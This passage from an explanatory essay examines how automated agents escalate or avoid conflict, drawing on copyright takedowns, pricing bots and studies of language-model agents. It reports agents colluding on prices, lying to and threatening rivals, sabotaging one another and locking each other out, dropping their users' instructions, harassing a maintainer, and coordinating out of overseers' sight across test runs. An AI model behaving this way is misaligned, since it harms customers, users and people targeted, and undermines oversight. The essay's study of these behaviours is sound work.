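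Copyright owners automated their filings in much the same way. Under American law, they can tell a search engine or a website to remove material that infringes their rights, and a company that ignores a valid notice risks liability. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied 108 million removal requests from a six-month period, nearly all sent to Google's search engine by automated systems. They examined a random sample of 1,826 by hand. In 4.2 per cent, the material plainly wasn't the work the sender claimed to own, which suggests about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. Another 28.4 per cent were of questionable validity, for instance because the use might have been legal.

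YouTube's matching system, Content ID, made about 2.2 billion copyright claims in 2024, by the company's own count. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 per cent of them and won most of the disputes. The low dispute rate might mean that the system is nearly always right, or that uploaders don't bother to contest mistakes or are afraid of a legal fight. The high success rate doesn't settle the matter, because people with strong cases are the most likely to dispute a claim. Platforms bear most of the cost of reviewing notices and have largely automated that work too. Senders risk very little by filing a mistaken notice, since American law penalises only those who knowingly misrepresent their claim.

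### When both sides have it

Health insurers in the United States use software to pick out claims for denial. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at one insurer, Cigna, had used such a system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

The health policy research group KFF found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that insurers on the federal marketplace denied 73 million in-network claims in 2023, or 19 per cent. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed their decisions in 44 per cent of those appeals. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, so 44 per cent is not the error rate for all denials, but it is high enough to suggest that many people with good grounds never appeal.

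Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance now draft an appeal from a patient's denial letter. If they raised the appeal rate to 10 per cent, insurers would face about 7 million appeals a year. That would amplify disputes on a large scale, but the costs would fall differently from those of lawsuits. The insurer has to read the first round of appeals itself, so each careless denial becomes more expensive for the company that made it. The insurer could respond by denying fewer claims. It could also have software reject the appeals, but patients would then need to go to an outside reviewer, which would begin to shift the cost to other people. Companies that sell appeal tools report many successes, but there is no good public data yet on which response is more common.

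Neighbours in England can object to a proposed building, and the council, not the objector or the developer, pays for officers to consider the objections. *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt, experts warn* (The Guardian, 2025) describes a service called Objector, which scans an application for grounds to object and writes the letter for £45. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours on their own objection. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing nonexistent cases and appeal decisions. Nobody has published a count of AI-written objections or an error rate for them.

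The number of letters ought to matter less here than in Tullock's contest, because councils are supposed to weigh planning arguments regardless of how many people make them. Copies of the same letter add no new arguments, but a chatbot can write a hundred different letters, and an officer has to read each one to find out whether it raises anything new. The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to its public consultations by theme, and councils could use something similar for objections. But then a resident who wrote her own letter about the drains may find that no person ever reads it, even though she did nothing to cause the flood of letters.

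### What the courts have tried

Judges have mostly punished fake citations, which are easy to prove and hard to excuse. The penalties have grown. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that in March a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay 109,700 dollars in sanctions and costs for AI-generated errors. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen recent employment suits in which judges warned or sanctioned people who were representing themselves. One man responded to his fine by asking another judge to cancel it, so the sanction led to another request for a judge to review.

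Courts have continued to find material made up by AI despite the penalties. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It had more than 1,200 entries in early April 2026, according to OPB, and more than 2,000 by mid-November, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). It grew by an average of three or four decisions a day. The database is a poor test of whether penalties deter people, because it counts only what judges catch. If judges started checking citations more carefully, the total could rise even while lawyers and litigants were becoming more honest.

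Sanctions for invented cases also don't address the larger problem, which is the time it takes to read long filings. A hundred pages of real citations take as long to read as a hundred pages of fake ones, and perhaps longer. Lawyers can be just as guilty of submitting such filings as people who represent themselves. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

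Disclosure rules have the same limitation. Shah and Levy write that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. Disclosure may help a judge decide which citations to check first, but it doesn't shorten the filing. A national approach looks unlikely for now. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that federal officials are close to shelving their effort to write AI rules, partly because of the burden on lawyers and partly because the officials can't agree on what counts as AI.

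Courts can address the volume of filings directly by limiting what people may file. They could already strike long filings and restrict people who abuse the system, and some judges now sound more willing to do so. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed one self-represented suit, commenting that a litigant can't dump hundreds of pages on a court and expect it to sift through them. Mach (2026) reports in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* that Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned in October that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings.

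For most cases, a page limit seems better than restricting who may file, because it reduces the paperwork in a suit without stopping anyone from suing. That is the right goal if the extra suits come mostly from old grievances and the extra paperwork is mostly escalation. A page limit would also have helped the woman with the five or six amended complaints. Restricting who may file makes sense for the few people who sue repeatedly, but most of the new plaintiffs appear to be first-timers.

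*The New Pro Se* argues that courts should adapt by training staff and sorting new cases faster, rather than restrict litigants. Shah and Levy would also consider sending simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts, or relaxing the guidance that stops federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. No one has published an estimate of how any of these measures would affect the number of filings or the time judges spend reading. The first good evidence may come from eviction cases. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes planned real-world tests with the Los Angeles Superior Court, in which software will check eviction cases for errors and refer tenants without lawyers to legal help.

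## What do bidding and pricing bots show about escalation?

Two sellers' pricing programs can keep responding to each other's prices with no person in between to slow them down, whereas a legal filing or a talk page comment eventually reaches someone who has to read it. Markets therefore show how agents affect each other when people don't intervene. They are a poorer guide to disagreements, because competitors may accept the same rules. If two bidders want the same lamp, or two sellers want the same customers, but they all accept the rules of the auction or shop, their agents have no contested norm to enforce.

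### Two sellers and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a biology lab at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, the head of the lab, kept reloading the page until he had worked out what the two sellers' programs were doing, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

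Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days (1.268³ ≈ 2.04).

Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds of increases bring that to within $100 of the peak price, $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath had noticed by then. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price fell to $134.97. If prices had started at about that level, the climb would have taken 51 days, so the programs may have run for seven weeks before either owner checked them.

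Neither seller can have wanted this, since nobody would pay millions for a textbook. Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to price it slightly below any other. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy. It had an excellent feedback record, so it could advertise the book, wait for a buyer who valued that record, and buy profnath's copy to fill the order. The extra 27 per cent would cover its costs and leave a profit.

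If he is right, the sellers' aims were compatible. With profnath at $106.23 and bordeebook at $134.97, profnath is the cheapest and bordeebook has its margin. But no pair of prices above zero satisfies both programs, because one requires bordeebook's price to be a fraction of a per cent above profnath's and the other requires it to be 27 per cent above. As with Mathbot and FrescoBot on Wikipedia, the agents conflicted without any disagreement between their principals.

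Prices spiral upwards whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the product would have been 0.9966 and prices would have halved in about 204 days, in a slow but otherwise ordinary price war. Neither the upward nor the downward loop has a natural stopping point.

A maximum price in either program would have stopped the escalation. If profnath's program had stopped at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at $254.12. Profnath would have lost nothing by being the only one to set a limit, because, unlike in a war of attrition, there was no prize for outlasting bordeebook.

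### Bidding with a ceiling

Online auctions have a built-in limit. On eBay, a bidder enters the maximum she is willing to pay, and the site's software bids for her up to that amount, raising her bid only as much as needed to keep her in the lead. Suppose Ruth and Desmond both want a brass garden sprayer, which is worth $80 to her and $100 to him, and bids rise in steps of $1. The software raises the price until it passes Ruth's maximum, and Desmond wins at about $81. He would have paid the same if he had entered $1,000. If neither had set a maximum, the bids would have kept climbing, as the price of the book did.

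On a wiki, the closest equivalent to an auction ceiling is a cap on the number of edits, such as the date-unlinking bot's self-imposed limit of one edit per page on Wikipedia. This cap stops the loop but doesn't settle who should win. An auction ceiling also reflects how much each bidder cares, so the one who cares more gets the sprayer and pays for it. When two bots each stop after one edit, the page stays as the later bot left it.

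Some bidders enter a low figure instead of their true ceiling and raise it whenever somebody outbids them, as Roth and Ockenfels (2002) point out in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*. Suppose Ruth does this, starting from $40. If Desmond enters his $100 on the first day, she keeps raising her bid until it reaches $80, and he pays $81. If he enters it ten seconds before the end, which bidders call sniping, she has no time to respond and he pays $41.

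Bidding at the last moment works on eBay because the auctions end at a fixed time. Amazon, which also ran auctions then, extended them until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Ruth would always have time to respond there, so Desmond would pay $81 no matter when he bid.

Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 eBay auctions with 240 Amazon auctions from late 1999 and early 2000. Someone bid in the last minute of 89 of the eBay auctions, but only one of the Amazon auctions. More experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay and slightly earlier on Amazon, a pattern that procrastination can't easily explain. Most of the snipers who answered a survey said they bid late to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. The sites may have attracted different kinds of people, but Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, found in controlled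 experiments that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference.

The same bidders, with the same ceilings, may raise each other's bids for days or bid only once each, depending on how the auction ends. Software that snipes for its users shortens the contest because it leaves the other side no time to reply. The seller then gets $41 instead of $81. Roth and Ockenfels describe an equilibrium in which everyone bids at the last moment, some bids fail to arrive, and the winner pays less. They call it a kind of implicit collusion against the seller.

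### When agents stop competing

A price war hurts sellers and helps their customers. If the sellers' agents avoid one, the sellers gain and their customers pay higher prices.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test by the company that makes the Claude models. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same wholesale price, and each was trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all the direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. (In another experiment in the same article, Claude agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other,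 so a reluctance to fight over prices doesn't carry over to everything.)

Anthropic counts the penny-matching as collusion, but matching alone is weak evidence of it. Sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price after a price war. Collusion differs from a price war in how far that price is above wholesale, and Anthropic gives no figure for this.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each seller chose its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents consistently priced above 1.47. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February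 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, the average price was 1.79.

Small changes in the instructions mattered a good deal. Pricing agents told to avoid anything that undermined profitability earned total profits close to the monopoly level. When agents were reminded that a lower price usually sells more, prices fell to an average of 1.69, still well above the competitive level. Bidding agents were just as sensitive to wording. In auctions where competition should push bids up to the item's full value, agents often bid well below it if told that lower bids mean higher profits, but bid roughly the full value if told that higher bids win more often.

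The agents also wrote plans for themselves, some of which warned against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Warnings about escalation therefore helped keep prices high, though they were apparently not a large part of the cause.

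A firm could strengthen this tendency without mentioning rivals. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers optimised agents' instructions for profit, the agents held prices more steadily, including in markets new to them.

Explicit deals seem less stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by the safety company Andon Labs. Three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

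Training can make such behaviour more or less likely. In an earlier version of this test, Claude formed cartels, lied and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. But a later model, Opus 5, was one of the three that coordinated prices in the 2026 test.

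### Truce or habit?

High prices don't prove that agents have resolved their conflict. In a cartel, the threat of retaliation keeps each seller from cutting its price. Sellers may also charge too much because they have misjudged the market, in which case a cut provokes no retaliation.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether pricing agents punish a rival's price cut or only adjust to it for immediate profit. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared the rival's next moves in the two versions. A seller that cares only about the current round's profit still lowers its own price by 29 to 44 per cent of the cut, so only a stronger response counts as punishment. Of nine models that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished. It matched cuts almost in full, but only two of its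 eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices.

Most of the others seemed to follow fixed habits. Multiplying every price and cost by ten should make no difference to a cartel, yet it lowered the prices of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from far above the monopoly level to roughly that level. Many agents wrote about price wars, but most of those never waged one. These results weaken the case for calling the high prices in such experiments collusion, though customers pay them either way. They also change the remedy, because a new competitor can undercut agents that price by habit and take their customers without starting a price war.

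How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a market for identical goods, where competition should drive prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw both firms' past prices and named a new price each round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and, every 25 rounds, set the odds that the software used to draw prices. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because in competition law it generally requires an agreement.

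### Would different agents compete harder?

Anthropic suggests that its agents colluded partly because copies of one model tend to act alike. Real sellers will often use different models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several kinds of difference between agents pushed prices down. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
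|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Even when a larger model faced a smaller one, prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

The low figures for four and five sellers may not hold for other models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) also ran markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four companies. Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others, since cutting its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 while theirs stayed the same would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. Even so, four Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over normal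 competition, and four Gemini agents captured 72 per cent. Four DeepSeek agents captured 24 per cent. Four GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that combined Gemini with other models were more collusive than markets containing only one of those models, because Gemini opened with a high price and the others settled just below it. Gemini also earned the least of the three models that colluded. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, which fits Tran and Yu's finding that few models punish.

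All these markets are simulated. The best field evidence Lee cites is a study by Assad and colleagues of older pricing software at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. In the war of attrition, too, the large effect appeared only when both sides had an agent.

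## Do language-model agents escalate when their users want incompatible things?

In the pricing tests, every seller gained if all the agents kept prices high, so the agents had a reason not to fight. In another test from August 2026, Anthropic removed that shared interest by giving three agents instructions that could not all be carried out. These agents also had far more ways to respond to an obstacle than Wikipedia's older bots. When FrescoBot deleted Mathbot's link text, Mathbot could only put it back, but a language model can write to whoever undid its work, or sabotage them.

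### Three languages for one program

In each run, three copies of one Claude model, each on its own computer, worked on the same Python program on a fourth machine. Anthropic told each copy to convert the program to a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). None of them knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model. It based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, though it doesn't describe the original case.

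The agents consistently ended up in what Anthropic calls a "turf war". They locked each other out of the shared machine, ran programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and made harmful code look like another agent's. Their acts became more harmful within hours, whereas the last revert between Mathbot and FrescoBot was no worse than the first. A count of reverts would miss this kind of escalation.

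Anthropic sorted the runs by how the fight ended:

- Force: an agent shuts the others out, for instance by taking away their access.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refuse to go on.
- Truce: all three agree on a way out, by standing down or by some other arrangement.
- Unsettled: none of these happens within the four hours.

| Model | How the fights ended | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Dozens unsettled after four hours |
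| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled, sometimes by force and then a truce | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, sometimes after force | Mostly within two hours |

Mythos 5 therefore reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs. Anthropic's count of truces includes some runs in which a Mythos agent first locked the others out, then let them back in and made peace. The 98 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the agents fought or how much damage they did before the truce. Anthropic concludes that a model that is better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily better at coordinating, and may instead resort to force sooner.

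The agents sometimes justified using force with reasons a person might give. One Mythos Preview agent, considering whether to revoke the others' access, weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable for everyone.

### Blaming without asking

Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and returns ten minutes later to find a TypeScript version in its place. Either an intruder or a colleague with different instructions could have made the change. According to Anthropic, every model it tested quickly assumed that the other agents were getting in its way on purpose.

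The agents skipped a step in Felstiner and colleagues' account of how disputes begin. They blamed the other agents and retaliated without first asking them for anything. This turned a mistaken suspicion into a real conflict. If the Rust agent shuts down the TypeScript agent's work to protect its own, the TypeScript agent is then right to suspect sabotage.

Agents that made peace usually did so after working out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised and explained the conflict in shared files or comments on code changes, and many removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity, but "I behaved badly". Anthropic blames the poor record of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. That seems plausible, but it is untested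 and mostly describes the behaviour rather than explaining it. Telling the agents about each other at the start would show how much of the fighting came from not knowing about each other's instructions.

Another of Anthropic's tests helps separate the effect of incompatible instructions from the effect of sharing a workspace. In it, up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided clashes by rarely editing files that other agents had written. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and then abandoned most of them, which was wasteful but not hostile. However, unlike the agents in the turf war, these agents had a forum and knew about each other, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of having a common goal.

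In the other test, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, which is more than 20,000 requests per accepted job. The agents had no disagreement, but each could improve its chances by asking more often, as in Tullock's contest. Language-model agents can evidently multiply their actions without a dispute, but Anthropic reports the sabotage only where their instructions conflicted.

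### Who got what from the truce?

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter by comparing the program's performance in each language and agreeing to use the one that performed best. In one run, the Rust agent noted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win an objective test, then proposed one. It also reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping", or picking the measure that suited it. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded politely and dropped their users' instructions.

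*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes the delegation as a failure even though the truce succeeded. The Rust user got everything she asked for, and anyone who relied on the program got one that worked. The other two users got nothing, and had no chance to object that speed was the wrong test. The TypeScript user, for example, might have chosen that language because her team knows no other. Her agent may not have known her reason, in which case it could not have raised the point even if it had bargained harder.

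In the agents' defence, the program could end up in only one language, so two of the three users were going to be disappointed whatever happened. A contest is also less wasteful than four hours of sabotage. By Hammond and colleagues' definition, the result may not count as conflict, just as a total victory for Ruth on the gardening wiki would not.

But the contest also produced results for each of the three languages, which people would have needed to make the choice themselves. The agents could have passed these to their users and waited. Much also depends on what the losing agents report. If the Go agent tells its user that it lost a contest and stopped, he can still complain to the others, but if it tells him the job is finished, he may not learn about the loss until months later.

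Anthropic counts it as a truce when an agent stands down and calls for a human, and also when an agent loses a contest. The people who disagree can still make the decision in the first case, but in the second the agent has already made it for them. The 98 per cent figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how often users got to make the decision.

### What the test can't show

Anthropic had no human teams for comparison, so the test can't measure amplification. Three programmers given the same three instructions might well have quarrelled, but they seem unlikely to have sabotaged each other's computers within hours, because one of them would probably have asked around the office first. The older models almost certainly did worse than most human teams would have. The comparison is less obvious for Mythos 5, because its agents fought but settled the conflict within a couple of hours, and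 human teams can take longer than that to resolve a dispute.

The researchers also built the conflict into the instructions and gave the agents full control of the shared machine. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the test is closer to a stress test, which can show how such a conflict develops but not how often one happens. An agent that couldn't lock others out could not have won by force, and might have made peace sooner or kept overwriting the others' work for the full four hours.

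Finally, all the models came from one company, and in each run the three agents were copies of the same model. Copies tend to act alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, another of Anthropic's tests, all the agents adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment. If a Mythos 5 agent offers a truce to two copies of itself, they will therefore probably accept. An Opus 4.6 agent might respond to the same offer by locking the Mythos 5 agent out.

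### Two contributors that people turned away

In two well-documented disputes outside the laboratory, a language-model agent argued with people over whether AI agents may contribute to a shared project at all. Both agents ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work for days on someone's computer and use its own online accounts.

The first dispute concerned matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal. Shambaugh gives two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every code contribution, to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also set this task aside to teach a beginner, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself.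 He thought that effort would be wasted on an agent.

The agent answered with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. According to heise online's *WTF*, the agent complained in the post that a 36 per cent speed-up from an AI was unwelcome while Shambaugh's own 25 per cent was fine. The agent had looked up his past work and personal details, and Shambaugh writes that it speculated about his insecurities and presented invented details as fact. A day later, after people had criticised the attack, a second post titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned" contained an apology for crossing a line, but the first post stayed online.

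Matplotlib would not have used the disputed code anyway, because after further discussion the maintainers decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine and wasn't worth the trouble. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute with AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never said, and had to retract it.

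The other agent, TomWikiAssist, began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts. It wrote several new articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing on 6 March, and the account then confirmed that it was an AI agent built on Claude. Wikipedia already had a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). One editor posted a string of characters meant to set off a safety feature in Claude models, and the agent fell silent. Another editor, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account as an unapproved bot under the approval system that governed the older bots.

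A few days later Chaotic Enby asked on the account's talk page what the agent had been for. It replied at length and named its operator. An editor tried the string again, this time without effect, and the agent posted a complaint headed "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and objected to the string, to questions about its operator and to the word "clanker", a slur for robots. The block kept it from posting on the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file one there for it. An administrator then revoked its talk page access too, and it continued on a blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

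In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block "Fair", so it accepted the rule that had stopped it and complained only about how people had treated it afterwards. In Hinds and Bailey's terms, a process conflict about unapproved bots had become a relationship conflict. The editors also contributed to this, since the string and the insult went beyond what they needed to keep a blocked account from editing. However, the agent's account is not wholly reliable. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes it as writing that it had been "editing for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but by The Wikipedian's dates it had been editing for less than a week.

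On 20 March, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to suggest improvements to an editor's own prose and to help with translation. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that the agent TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the change, which passed by 40 votes to 2. Editors were arguing about language models before TomWikiAssist. Chaotic Enby, who proposed the guideline, told 404 Media that editors had been divided before but that "the mood was shifting" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

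A vote of 40 to 2 suggests that the editors who take part in such discussions now mostly agree about AI-written articles. They agree less about agents. The guideline is about text, and an agent can do plenty on Wikipedia without writing any, such as sorting articles into categories. The Wikipedian found editors arguing over whether the existing rule against "bot-like editing" covers an agent that works at a human pace. Some thought it did, while others pointed out that concerns about older bots had mostly been about speed and volume.

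### What the operators did

Both stories spread as tales of machines with a grudge, but each agent had an operator who had shaped what it did. TomWikiAssist belonged to Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, who told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's statement along with the file that set the agent's personality. The accounts of the operators and agents divide the work roughly like this:

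| Act | Operator's part | Agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist's articles | Set a general direction | Chose the topics and published without review |
| TomWikiAssist's complaint | Apparently changed its code beforehand | Wrote the complaint |
| TomWikiAssist's blog posts | "Might have suggested" writing about the experience | Wrote the posts |
| MJ Rathbun's code changes | Told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software | Found projects and proposed changes |
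| MJ Rathbun's attack | Told it to blog often and to answer people itself | Chose the target and wrote the post |

TomWikiAssist's blog posts, which drew most of the press attention, are therefore poor evidence that an agent will carry on a dispute unprompted. The complaint is better evidence, but Jacobs may have made it possible. The editor whom the agent accused searched its public code and found signs that Jacobs had changed the code between the two uses of the string, which would explain why the string worked only once.

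The attack on Shambaugh is the strongest candidate for something an agent started by itself. The operator denied ordering it or reading it before it was published. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the timing of the account's activity, which he and a reader reconstructed. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the operator's denial was anonymous and can't be checked, and the operator could have sent the agent a message at any time during those 59 hours.

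The agent's personality file makes it easier to believe that no one directed the attack. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down was added. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

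He also argues that the exact degree of autonomy hardly matters to anyone but researchers, because personalised harassment is now easy either way. He is right about the danger to the next target, but how much the agent amplified the conflict does depend on its autonomy. If the agent acted undirected, its operator had no quarrel with Shambaugh, and there would have been no dispute without the agent. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent saved someone who was already annoyed a few hours of research and typing.

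The operator said that when the agent messaged him about comments on its code, he usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent did bring some of these exchanges to him, and he told it to deal with them alone. When it passed on the criticism of its attack, he told it to "act more professional", and he left it running for six days after the attack. That message may have contributed to the apology, in which case the truce, like the blog, was not purely the agent's idea.

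These two cases don't show that agents usually react to rejection this way, because both became famous when the agents protested publicly. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings. It shut down without protest and editors blocked it, and probably few people outside Wikipedia have heard of it. Nobody has counted how many agents leave quietly, or compared their reactions with those of human contributors, some of whom also write furious posts about the volunteers who rejected them.

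### Less fighting, more collusion

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that training agents to get along has its own dangers, and looks at what different kinds of training might teach them.

AI companies already train some agents to work as subordinates of another agent. OpenAI believes this training helped to cause an incident in which its agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, set up a hidden message board and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". Other agents could persuade an agent that defers this easily to back down in a conflict, but they could just as easily persuade it to disregard its user's instructions.

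Training agents to compete has the opposite drawback. An agent that has learned to resist manipulation by other agents may pursue its task so persistently that it fights with them, and may also become harder for people to correct. Anderson expects that more aggressive training could make agents so persistent that even a subtle mistake in their instructions starts a conflict. Rewarding each agent for its share of a joint task is not clearly better, because agents can then gain by exaggerating their contributions or by hiding their work so that others can't take credit for it.

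Anderson also does not think that a second model could simply monitor for bad behaviour and penalise it. As long as fighting or colluding helps an agent earn a high reward, training pushes the agent to do so less visibly, or even to collude with the model grading it.

Mythos 5 illustrates the problem well, though the argument rests on a handful of incidents rather than a measured trade-off. The model reached a truce in 98 per cent of Anthropic's runs. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of it also used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be independent. The two settings differ in many ways, so a general willingness to cooperate may not explain both results.

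Other results from Anthropic suggest that better judgement can ease this kind of trade-off. In one test, an agent had to make decisions using four sources, one of which lied. In another, a group of four agents could reach the right answer only if it believed the one member who knew something the others didn't. An agent can't do well on both tests by simply trusting everyone or trusting nobody. Mythos 5 did best on both. It made the right decision about 85 per cent of the time even when the bad source lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents found the right answer in about 85 per cent of cases, against 17 to 36 per cent for the other models.

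Deciding whom to believe and deciding when to give way are separate judgments, but both depend on who is asking. In the contest over the three languages, a better Go agent would have stopped its sabotage as soon as another agent explained the conflict, but kept following its own user's instruction until that user withdrew it. Training the agent to defer more to everyone would help stop the sabotage but make it more likely to abandon the instruction. Training it to be more persistent would have the opposite effects.

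## Do people press a dispute harder through an agent?

Ruth might treat Desmond differently when she delegates her edits to a script, although the examples so far have mostly assumed that delegation doesn't change the people behind the agents. She writes the script before she knows what he will do, she isn't there when it undoes his work, and she may never have to spell out how far it should go. Researchers have found that people acting through a machine were more cooperative in some settings, and much less honest in others, than people acting in person.

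### Deciding before the quarrel starts

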